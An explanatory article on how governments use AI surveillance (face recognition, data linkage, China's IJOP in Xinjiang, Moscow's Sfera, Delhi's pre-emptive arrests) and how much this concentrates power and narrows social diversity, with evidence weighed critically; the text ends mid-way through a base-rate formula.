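# AI surveillance, authoritarian control and social diversity

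## What is claimed about AI surveillance and social diversity

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning to identify, track, classify or predict people from cameras, phones, records or messages. Police use it to match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, censors to search millions of posts for forbidden ones, and security agencies to rank people by the trouble they might cause. Governments that buy these systems usually cite public order, national security or modernisation. Critics claim that AI surveillance concentrates power and makes a society less diverse than it would otherwise be, with a narrower range of ways of life, identities, opinions and independent associations.

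That is really several claims, and they form a chain:

1. A government collects data about people from cameras, phones, official records and messages.
2. Software picks out individuals in the data and scores them for risk.
3. Officials act on the results. They question or detain someone, delete a post, block a journey.
4. Other people notice and adjust what they say, wear, read and join, although no official has approached them.
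5. Society becomes more uniform, and power moves towards the people at the centre who run the system.

Each link can hold or fail separately. After the protests of 2022, the Iranian government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the rule on covering their hair. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that women did not adjust as expected and kept defying the rule in public. The evidence from China is harder to interpret. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), points out that public dissent, as counted by the China Dissent Monitor, has kept rising while digital control has deepened. The paper also allows that surveillance may be suppressing dissent that would otherwise occur, so a rising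 count alone cannot show that surveillance deters nobody.

If one step works poorly, the later steps do not necessarily fail. During the covid pandemic, a colour code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places in China. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. This required no prediction. People who believe that a camera recognises faces may also behave as though it does, even if it doesn't. So proof that the software is inaccurate does not settle whether it changes a society.

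### Authoritarian regimes and authoritarian practices

Much of this debate is about what is called "digital authoritarianism", and "authoritarian" has two senses that are easily confused. In comparative politics, it describes a regime that does not hold periodic free and fair elections. In this sense, the subject covers a definite list of countries. The V-Dem Project, which measures democracy worldwide, counts 92 autocracies and finds that 41% of the world's population lives in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, according to its latest figures, reported by Fortune (2026).

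The other sense describes what people in power do. The international relations scholar Marlies Glasius (2018), in *Taking off the blinkers*, objected that the regime sense defines authoritarianism only as a shortage of democracy, focuses too much on elections, and treats the whole state as either authoritarian or democratic. She proposed studying authoritarian practices instead. She defines these as patterns of actions, in an organised setting, by which a political actor sabotages accountability to the people under its control by cutting off their access to information or disabling their voice. A false story that several officials repeat over months qualifies, but a single lie from a politician does not. Her example of a disabled voice is Hungary's media law of 2010, which created a government-controlled board with the power to impose ruinous fines on broadcasters. Hungarian media grew more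 cautious even though the board does not formally censor anyone.

If "authoritarian" describes practices, it can apply to democracies too. A government can win a fair election and still run a scoring system that neither parliament nor the people it scores know about. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) lists cases roughly like this. Dutch members of parliament learned about SyRI, a secret model that scored people for welfare fraud, only through leaks. London's Metropolitan Police used live face recognition at protests, and judicial review came months later. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) also applies the term to practices for this reason, and compares six systems from the United States to China.

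Glasius warns against stretching the term "authoritarian practice" to cover everything unpleasant that a state does. By her definition, a camera network that runs under published rules and that a court can switch off may invade privacy without being an authoritarian practice, provided the people under the cameras can find out what officials are doing and object to it. Barez and colleagues doubt that people usually can, because they think liberal institutions offer partial resistance at best once a government invokes security or a vendor invokes trade secrets. However, their evidence is a set of cases in which these checks failed, which does not show how often the checks work. In the chain of claims, an authoritarian practice is an act that represses people or escapes accountability, whatever kind of government commits it.

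### Stability maintenance

Much of the evidence on every link comes from China. Officials there have a particular reason to want AI surveillance, because their careers depend on stability maintenance (*weiwen*), their term for preventing protest, petitioning and disorder.

Wang and Minzner (2015), in *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, trace the arrangement to the leadership's alarm at the Tiananmen movement of 1989 and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. In February 1991 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a joint directive requiring party leaders at every level to set targets for social order and tie local officials' pay and promotion to them. The targets also carried a veto, so an official who missed them could lose credit for good results in everything else, including economic growth.

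Petitions are the clearest example of how this works in practice. A Chinese citizen with a grievance against local officials, such as over a demolished house, can take a complaint to a higher office in the provincial capital or Beijing. Each trip counts against the officials at home. The human rights group Dui Hua translated a May 2013 newspaper column about the city of Hefei. The city's party secretary had just proposed ranking its districts every month by their number of "abnormal" petitions. Officials from the two worst districts would be "invited to tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. After two bad months in a row they would have to meet the party secretary, and after three months at the top of the list they could lose their posts. The national petition office had stopped ranking provinces this way only that March.

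The columnist complained that such a system counts petitioners but doesn't measure whether anyone has solved their problems. Wang and Minzner write that local authorities in many places then hired thugs to intercept petitioners on the road and pressured their relatives. They also made concessions, since buying off an angry group keeps the numbers down. One deputy township head in Sichuan resigned in 2013, saying that stability work took four months of his year and left him four months for real government.

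Xi Jinping's government has replaced the term "stability maintenance" with "Safe China", which is a broader programme. Trevaskes and Lin (2024) explain in *Integrating Stability Maintenance into Comprehensive Governance* that stability maintenance mostly reacted to trouble, while Safe China is meant to prevent it. Its first priority is "political security", meaning above all the security of the party. The idea of risk has also widened. Tianjin's regulations list resisting "bad culture", teaching ethnic unity and guiding religions to adapt to socialist society as duties under political security. The pursuit of stability therefore affects social diversity directly, even without surveillance software.

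Zhen Wang's *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (2018) argues that the old ranking of targets, with the veto at the top, no longer describes how the party judges its officials. Stability does not necessarily count for less. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* reports that the criteria have moved since 2012 from growth in output towards a wider set that includes livelihoods, the environment and social stability, and that the party ran a campaign from February to July 2026 to press these criteria on leading officials.

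### What "less diverse" could mean

Nobody can measure "social diversity" as a lump. It helps to divide it into three things that a researcher could count, at least roughly:

- **Group life** covers the languages people speak, how they worship and how they dress. One could count pupils who learn in a minority language, or people at Friday prayers.
- **Opinion and conduct** covers what people think, say, read and do as individuals. Surveys, posts and search records all bear on it.
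- **Independent association** covers the clubs, unions, congregations and charities that people run without the state. Here the count is of organisations, and of how many can choose their own leaders.

A state can restrict one kind of social diversity without restricting others. It could leave private opinion alone and still close every independent union, or ban the headscarf without caring about its wearers' views on taxes.

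Official policy in China puts pressure on diversity in group life, opinion and association. *Serving the People by Controlling Them* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey, 2025), a study from the China research institute MERICS, finds that the leadership regards the growing variety of Chinese society as fragmentation, a source of "hidden ruptures". The leadership responds to group differences by promoting a national identity centred on the Han majority, and a law on ethnic unity was in preparation when the study was written. It responds to differences of opinion with political education. To extend its reach into associations, the party founded the Society Work Department in 2023, which builds up its presence in small firms, trade associations and volunteer groups. A 2021 guideline already required a party cell in every firm with 50 or more employees.

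Grünberg and colleagues call these programmes "largely human-driven". If Chinese society does become more uniform, teachers, party cells and neighbourhood volunteers may have caused much of the change. A researcher who looked only at places with many cameras and little open disagreement would attribute all of it to the cameras.

Each of the three can be divided further into expressed diversity, the differences people show in public, and private diversity, the differences they keep to themselves. Suppose ten people work in a shop and share a group chat. When the owner announces new shifts, five of them complain in the chat. Then the owner joins it. At the next announcement, all ten send a thumbs-up, and the same five complain at home. Expressed diversity has disappeared from the chat, but private diversity is unchanged. The economist Timur Kuran calls what the five are doing preference falsification,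 which means publicly stating views that one does not privately hold.

Most of the available data record expressed diversity, because observers can see posts, clothes and crowds but not private views. Rulers have the same limitation, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that feigned loyalty therefore misleads them about how much discontent there is. A drop in critical posts is good evidence that people have become careful, but poor evidence that they have come to agree. Losing expressed diversity still matters even when private views survive intact, since the five in the shop might never have learned of each other if the owner had been in the chat from the start.

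### What AI makes cheaper

States watched their citizens closely long before machine learning. The usual comparison is with the Stasi, East Germany's security service. According to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants. That is about one employee for every 160 inhabitants and one informant for every eight to 32, though the informant figures are disputed.

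Software now does part of the work those people did. The largest saving is in watching people. The same three political scientists, quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, write that nobody has to pay a program to read text messages, go through social media or follow someone's movements. Searching records also gets easier. A paper file is useful only to an officer who knows that it exists and where it is kept, but African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* observes that in many states AI makes scattered records searchable. A government can also buy some of this technology ready-made, whereas the Stasi had to recruit and train its staff over decades.

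AI has not reduced the labor of acting on what the software finds in the same way, because someone still has to decide whether an alert deserves a visit and then make the visit. China has one of the most elaborate digital systems in the world, but it also has 4.5 million grid workers, or about one for every 310 people. These are paid staff and volunteers who each look after a small block of households. Trevaskes and Lin describe them as delivering welfare services and reporting what they notice while doing so. They are not secret police, and the comparison with the Stasi's payroll is loose, but their number suggests that AI has been added to human surveillance in China more than it has replaced it.

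### The main positions

People who study the subject disagree mostly about whether the scoring works and whether the watched population gives way.

Some hold that AI decisively strengthens autocrats because it lets them find and deter opponents on a scale no informer network could match. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues made this case in 2020, and Democracy Digest repeats their figure that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. The dates fit the spread of the internet better than the spread of AI, and much else changed after 2000, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of face recognition. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named mass surveillance among four AI technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, The Decoder reported.

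A second group of researchers argues that AI is an unreliable tool for autocrats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system used to find rare dissidents must either flag many harmless people or miss real opponents. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened citizens leave little useful information for the software to learn from.

Carrozza and colleagues take a third view, that AI helps aspiring autocrats most, since established ones already had other means of control.

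## How cameras, phones and records are joined into one system

Systems that score people need data about them, and much of the equipment that collects it is already in the street. On 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on face recognition across SmartView, a network of cameras on lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that only a small number of trained officers may use the face search. A supervisor must approve each use, and the police may keep face data for up to 180 days. They also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026) points out that anyone who walks through a connected mall may then have their image sent to the police.

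### From a face to a name

When someone walks past one of these cameras, a typical face recognition system finds the face in the picture, then turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. No single number stands for the nose or the eyes. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people until pictures of one person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people.

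The system then compares her template with stored ones. A common method treats the two lists as arrows, *a* and *b*, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score *s* is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. An operator sets a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. If the threshold is 0.6 and the woman's template scores 0.72 against a stored photograph, the system returns the name attached to that photograph. If the template scores 0.55, the system returns nothing, even if the photograph is of her.

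CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, explains that a score of 0.72 measures how similar two pictures are and does not mean a 72% chance that they show the same person. Bad light or an old photograph can lower the score of a true match, and a stranger who looks like someone on the list can score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers.

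Confirming an identity is much easier than searching a crowd. When a woman presents her passport at a gate, the system compares her face only with the photograph in it. She stands still, faces the camera and wants the match to succeed. On the street, she may not know the camera is there, and the system has to compare her with everyone on a list. If the list has 10,000 people, the system has 10,000 chances to find somebody who resembles her. A similarity threshold that works well at the gate can therefore be far too low for the street.

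Whom the system can identify also depends heavily on which list the police search. It should return no name for most passers-by if the list is a watchlist of wanted people, but a national register of identity photographs lets it name almost anyone, including someone whom no one suspected until she stood in a particular crowd.

### From a name to a file

A name is more useful when other databases contain it too. In China people have to prove their identity to buy a train ticket or register a SIM card, so the same identity number appears in both sets of records. An analyst who gets a woman's number from a face match can look up her journeys and her phone. The phone company's records show which masts the phone has connected to, and so roughly where she has been. Her payments show what she bought and when, and the household register shows who lives with her. These lookups require only a shared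 identifier and permission to search, or at least nobody to stop it, so they can be done without machine learning.

When two sets of records share no identifier, software can match them by time and place. If a phone is repeatedly near the cameras that record a particular face when they record it, the phone probably belongs to that person. A county government in south-western China bought a platform for about $200,000 to analyse people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations", according to procurement documents cited in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (The New York Times, 2025).

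Surveillance systems often use records that agencies collected for other purposes. Moscow introduced Sfera, its metro face recognition system, as a more modern way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues found that it draws on passport databases and the records of public services and local administration, and that police have used it to detain people who joined protests. In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, the police platform takes in medical and utility records and data on second-hand cars.

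Errors also spread through these connections. Sania and colleagues note that American police databases are often out of date or wrong. If an officer recovers a stolen car and nobody deletes the entry, every camera connected to the database will keep flagging the car's owner as a thief.

### City brains and number-plate networks

A "city brain" is a platform that combines a city's camera feeds, sensor data and departmental records so that software can analyse them and officials can respond. The name is best known from Hangzhou, where the technology company Alibaba began using traffic data to control traffic lights in 2016. The same feeds can guide an ambulance or show the police a growing crowd. Liyanage (2025) studies city brains as tools of "precision authoritarianism", meaning control aimed at particular people rather than at everyone.

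AI can also combine these sources to look for protests. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent by police in Fujian province for a system that compares sound sensor data, camera footage and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" early. The patent shows what the police would like to build, but they may never have built it.

Chinese cities may not have fully connected their surveillance systems. ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020 and judged the coordination of the equipment "partial at best". Departments buy from different companies at different times, and a police bureau may not want to share its data with the transport office, so a city can have a control room full of screens even though the systems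 behind them aren't connected.

The American company Flock Safety has built a network without one government at the centre. Its cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each number plate and stores it with the time and place. The system can alert officers when a plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. It also keeps records of vehicles that nobody was looking for, so an officer can later search for where a car has been. The vehicle register links the plate to the name of the car's keeper, who may not be the driver.

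According to Sania and colleagues, Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, puts the network at over 120,000 cameras and 20 billion scans a month. That would be about 5,500 scans per camera per day, which is plausible for a busy road. Hively (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* that the system also logs "vehicle signatures", pedestrians and drone footage in searchable databases.

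Each customer owns its data, but thousands of agencies can search the shared database, as DeFlock The USA describes in *One Camera Network, Thousands of Police Logins* (2026). Officers must record a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues found that many reasons were too vague to audit. They also found that informal sharing gave federal agencies a way around state laws. A town council that approved a few cameras to catch car thieves may have contributed to a national tracking system without voting on one. The council can still withdraw its cameras, and at least ten local governments have moved to restrict or drop theirs, according to a TechCrunch report listed in Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026).

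### What language and vision models add

Older systems could search for a face or a number plate, but for most other things someone had to watch the footage. New models let police search by description, where an automatic search previously required a matching image. The Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) gives the example of "a woman wearing a red hat", a query that now works on products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras.

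Systems that search video from a written description usually work much like face matching. One network turns pictures into lists of numbers, another does the same with words, and training gives a picture and its description similar numbers. The search then returns the footage whose numbers best match those of the query. Police no longer need a name or photograph to start looking for someone. A search for "people holding up blank paper", the symbol of China's protests in 2022, would presumably work as well as one for a red hat.

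Cameras can also label behaviour as it happens. Olcott lists alerts for erratic driving, crowds forming, unauthorised entry and people lingering by bridges, which may indicate a suicide attempt. 钛媒体's *海康，被AI改写* (2026) describes an exhibition in Shanghai in July 2026 where visitors asked a Hikvision camera what scene was in front of it and whether there were any safety risks, and the camera displayed its findings on a screen.

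Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that firms at a police equipment show in Beijing were advertising cameras that measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". These advertisements are poor evidence that the products work. A camera can estimate a pulse from small changes in skin colour, but there is no agreed physical sign of a motive for it to measure.

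Olcott's evidence on the Chinese upgrade is better because it comes from procurement documents and people who know the contracts. China built most of its current camera network in the mid-2010s, and the cameras have aged badly, especially in hot and humid places. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public, the minister of public security told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Local governments have begun to do so, mostly in crowded urban areas and around government and military buildings.

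The 12 tenders that the Financial Times reviewed had modest budgets, ranging from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. The town of Yaodu in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan ($760) per camera. Analysts estimate that the first generation cost 300 billion yuan. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would still be less than a tenth of that.

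Local governments are short of money, and new AI cameras can cost three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. People in the street would not notice the change. In Hangzhou, where Hikvision has its headquarters, industry executives told Olcott that it had already saved police a lot of time. The executives have an interest in saying so, but saving time is a much smaller claim than predicting unrest.

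### What Geedge Networks built and what it planned

Cameras cover public places, but people conduct much of their lives over the phone network. The best evidence on how a company joins that data comes from Geedge Networks, a Beijing firm that makes censorship and monitoring systems. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's "Great Firewall", founded it in 2018. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 GiB of documents, source code and programs from Geedge and a related state laboratory.

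Geedge had built and delivered its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which sits in the data centres that carry a country's internet traffic. An operator can read unencrypted pages and passwords, and can block a connection for one user or for everyone. Encryption hides the content, but machine learning can often detect from traffic patterns that someone is using a VPN, a tool for getting round censorship. Analysts use a second program, Cyber Narrator, to locate each mobile user and follow groups of users in an area. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, the equipment reportedly monitored as many as 81 million connections at once in Myanmar. The number of people monitored would have been smaller, since one phone can open dozens of connections.

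Other functions were still being tested. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes a project in Xinjiang, begun in 2022, that draws a graph of a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. Another function alerts officials when a chosen person changes SIM card, makes an international call or enters a particular area. Global Voices lists the area alert among the features of the Xinjiang tests, but Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that Geedge was still considering it for individual users.

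*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on minutes and progress reports in which Geedge's researchers explored using large language models to combine location histories, social ties and browsing records. The researchers wanted profiles of people they considered "harmful", including what those people might do next and with whom. Such a model could in principle briefly summarize months of intercepted data about a person, which would otherwise take an analyst days.

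In 2024, the researchers complained of "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run large models. They turned towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Benson and Goldstein attribute much of the shortage to American export controls and argue for stricter ones. The timing fits, but they also note that Chinese demand for chips was rising sharply in the same period. They acknowledge that the systems' current capabilities are unclear. The papers end in 2024 and don't show what Geedge has built since.

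Geedge's technology gives Myanmar's military government the means to target activists, journalists and dissidents. But Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, found no direct evidence that the government had used it to do so.

### How researchers count what governments have built

*The world’s largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* (McGregor, 2020) states that China has over half of all the surveillance cameras in use. Nobody has counted the world's cameras, so any such share is an estimate. The figure of 350 million cameras worldwide in 2016, for example, comes from IHS Markit, a market research company. Such companies estimate the number of installed cameras from sales, shipments and assumptions about how long a camera lasts.

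These totals also mix police cameras with those in shops and car parks. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* warns that many rankings of the "most surveilled" places include private cameras that may have no link to the police. One such ranking put the United States first in the world, with 15.3 cameras per 100 people. Even a single police network can be hard to count. When Hong Kong switched on face recognition, the Global Times put the number of SmartView cameras at over 10,000, while an Agence France-Presse report in Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) put it at over 5,000. None of these totals is a good measure of how many people a government can identify.

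Procurement records are more informative because they name the buyer and describe what the equipment should do. ChinaFile used them to find that orders rose nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019. But a tender shows only that an agency intends to buy something. Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, and one of Olcott's sources blamed payment problems. A researcher who counted only the original notices would have missed the withdrawal. Agencies can also keep sensitive purchases out of public records.

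Company documents describe products in more detail, but manufacturers write many of them to win customers. Leaked papers are more candid, since engineers complain in them about what doesn't work, but they cover only the company whose files were leaked, and only up to the date the files were copied. Source code shows that a function exists but doesn't show whether officials have used it.

A different approach is to look for the cameras themselves. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, did this with Google Street View, following a suggestion by Turtiainen and colleagues, and later research on protest builds on their method. They took 100,000 random points on the roads of each of 16 cities, ran software that looks for cameras in the pictures, and had people check every detection. They then corrected for the cameras that the software overlooked and the streets that the pictures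 did not show:

*K* = *n* / (*c* × *r*)

*K* is the estimated number of cameras in a city, *n* is the number that the checkers confirmed, *c* is the share of the roadside that the pictures cover, and *r* is the share of visible cameras that the software finds, which was 0.63 in a test on San Francisco. In Boston, the checkers confirmed 516 cameras and the pictures covered about half of the roadside, so the estimate is 516 / (0.50 × 0.63), or about 1,600 cameras.

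Across the 16 cities, none of them in mainland China, estimated density ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul. These are probably underestimates, because the method misses indoor cameras, hidden ones and most doorbell cameras. For New York it gives 10,100 cameras, fewer than the 18,000 that the city's police can reportedly access. The researchers also assumed that the software performed as well elsewhere as in San Francisco. Because of a coding error, they used the oldest suitable picture of each place instead of the newest, so some images of Seoul or Tokyo could date from as early as 2007.

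A photograph of a camera cannot show who owns it, whether it is switched on, or whether it is connected to face recognition. It is just as hard for outsiders to establish how well a system performs. Sania and colleagues compared six systems and found substantial public information about testing for only two, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the face recognition vans used by British police. The Hong Kong police say they log every use of SmartView's face search. Those logs would show how often officers search for a face, which outsiders cannot work out by counting cameras.

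## How systems flag people before they act

After a government combines its records, someone has to decide which entries count as warnings. The best-documented system for doing this is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang began using around 2016. It combines records on the region's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

Most of what outsiders know about IJOP comes from the mobile app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineer it, and described the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers. They could read the forms that officials fill in and the code behind those forms, but not the central program that picks which people to flag. Their version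 of the app dates from November 2017, and the rules may have changed since.

### What counts as suspicious in Xinjiang

Some of IJOP's data comes from machines. Cameras and checkpoints record faces and identity cards, and some checkpoints also collect the identifying numbers of people's phones without notifying them. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also draws on electricity readings and parcel deliveries. Officials gather the rest on home visits, and the app has fields for a person's height, blood type, bank account and religious status.

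Many of the rules compare two records, or check one record against a limit. The platform can send an official to investigate someone who

- buys petrol for a car registered to somebody else;
- uses more electricity than normal;
- has a phone, car or identity card that has dropped out of the records;
- has stayed abroad "too long"; or
- is related to a person who has a new phone number.

The app also treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. Much of this conduct is legal in China, where no law limits how long citizens can stay abroad.

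If a family's electricity use jumps, IJOP sends an official the name, the dates and the meter reading. The official visits the family, but the app doesn't require him to tell them why. He picks an explanation for the increase from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation", then records whether the police should investigate further.

When a card, phone or face matches a listed person at a checkpoint, the app instructs the officer to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from police detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and explained that they updated the list every day.

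### From an alert to a camp

Leaked documents known as the China Cables show what officials did with the names. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published these classified papers from Xinjiang in 2019. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news", but a specialist in classified Chinese documents found that they matched the official templates exactly.

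*"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (ICIJ, 2019) covers one week in June 2017, when IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures. Within days, officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two in three, to "education and training", the government's term for the internment camps. They detained another 706 on criminal grounds, placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508. These figures leave about 400 people unaccounted for. Some of the people not sent to camps had moved away, or had died while somebody else went on using their documents.

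The bulletin also tells officials to weigh the tags the platform has attached to a person when choosing a measure. It tells them to treat someone more severely if he has several tags or belongs to a group whose members have them.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom IJOP had flagged and officials had then detained, with reasons for individual cases. One woman, "Ms T", was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Others were listed for studying the Quran without permission, travelling to another part of China, or repeatedly switching off their phones. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the list, and about four in five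 of those people were there because of a relative's conduct. None of the entries for that 10% contains an accusation of committing or planning violence.

The list covers only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many they questioned and let go. Not every detention started with a computer. An official told Human Rights Watch that local quotas led his colleagues to arrest people for drunkenness, street fights or laziness. Later, the same officials began clearing alerts without really checking them. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields and write down that he had.

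### How much of this is machine learning?

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of IJOP appeared to work through "simple conditional statements", such as flagging a driver for investigation if they don't own the car. For example, ICIJ's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists 4,122 people because each had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times. A clerk could write that search in a few minutes, without machine learning.

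Sania and colleagues describe a system in which advanced computer vision collects the inputs and fairly crude rules determine the response. This fits the published evidence better than the account of James Mulvenon, the specialist who checked the leaked papers. He told ICIJ that IJOP is a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement. He could be right about parts of the central program, which Human Rights Watch never saw.

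These two parts of the system go wrong in different ways. Face recognition can mistake one woman for another, and a better model will do so less often. The rule about foreign calls correctly identified Ms T as someone who had received calls from abroad. The error was in treating those calls as a sign of danger, so better software would still have flagged her.

### Moscow's list of past protesters

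Sfera, the face recognition system in Moscow's metro, uses an even simpler rule. It flags people whose faces match a police list, which includes people previously charged over protests.

OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023), from a Russian human rights group, quotes court papers that show how an alert leads to a police stop. At about 1 p.m. on 22 August 2022, a Sfera operator texted two officers that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. The officers asked her to leave the train and took her to the police unit. In another case, an officer received an alert about a man at 7:44 p.m., and police had stopped him on the platform by 7:46 p.m.

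OVD-Info knew of 595 cases in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, police detained people "preventively", on days when the authorities feared a protest, whether or not anyone had planned one. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* dates 37 of these detentions to Victory Day and 43 to Russia Day, together more than half. Police released most of the Russia Day detainees within hours. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, police told one woman that people with past administrative arrests could not enter the metro that day.

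Officials, not a predictive model, assumed that someone who had protested before might do so again on a holiday, and the cameras only found her. Facial recognition can also correctly identify someone who shouldn't be on the list. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes a reporter named Ivanov, whose picture Sfera had taken from a post about his release after he covered an anti-war demonstration. The police who detained him didn't know why the system had flagged him.

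A list like this is easy to reuse. According to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025), police detained a 19-year-old in the metro while his court challenge to his draft order was pending. About 20 other young men in similar circumstances were reportedly being held at the same conscription centre. Their court challenges, which were lawful, appear to have put them on the list.

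### Arrests on the way to a protest in Delhi

Police in India have recently made pre-emptive arrests on a much larger scale. The Cockroach Janta Party, a youth protest movement, had called a demonstration for 10 October 2026 at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, to demand that the chief election commissioner resign. In July, the movement had camped there for days and forced out the education minister.

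*Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) reports that police intelligence units tracked at least 200 groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram. From these they compiled a database of about 500 organisers and a list of roughly 100 independent reporters. Officers then telephoned people, visited their homes and took some of them off trains and arriving flights. *How police are trying to stop protesters from reaching Delhi* (Mehrotra and Rout, 2026) collects reports of warnings, calls to families and detentions from Delhi and four other states. Police also used older methods. Officers told Hindustan Times that they had checked hotel registers (*Deployment, detention, surveillance*, 2026).

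The number of people detained before they had done anything is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Over 1,000 detained across Delhi ahead of protest against CEC* (2026) reports over 1,000 that morning, when police said they were preventing "mass mobilisation". Sinha puts the total at over 5,000, and The Pioneer's *Over 7,000 detained as protest splinters across Capital* (2026) puts it at 7,000 by 5 p.m. The larger totals include people detained while raising slogans in the street, so not all of these detentions were pre-emptive.

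It is also unclear how many people the software picked out. Even if police had caught all 500 organisers in the database, nine in ten of Sinha's 5,000 detainees would not have been in it. Checkpoints, closed metro stations and 35,000 security personnel could explain most of the other detentions.

Sinha writes that police also had face recognition at choke points. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that Delhi Police told the Supreme Court they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site of the July protest within a week, and had used the system for nothing else. How reassuring that is depends on who is in the database. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (2026) notes that police records include a vague category of "bad characters", and that the Indian Express revealed a dataset of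 "habitual protesters" in 2019.

### The calibration dilemma

In Xinjiang, Moscow and Delhi, officials mostly looked for people who met a stated condition or were already on a list. A more ambitious system would scan everyone and estimate who is likely to cause trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such a system faces a "calibration dilemma" that no update will remove. As with face matching, a lower threshold catches more of the people sought but also more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless people but misses more opponents.

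The rarity of real opponents makes the problem worse. Their example is a city-sized population of one million people, ten of whom are real threats, and a system that is 99% accurate. The accuracy has to apply to each group separately, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 999,990 people in a million and still be useless. So the system catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

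- true flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false flags: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About 10,010 people are on the resulting list, and only 0.1% of them are real threats. In general, the share of flagged people who are real targets is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

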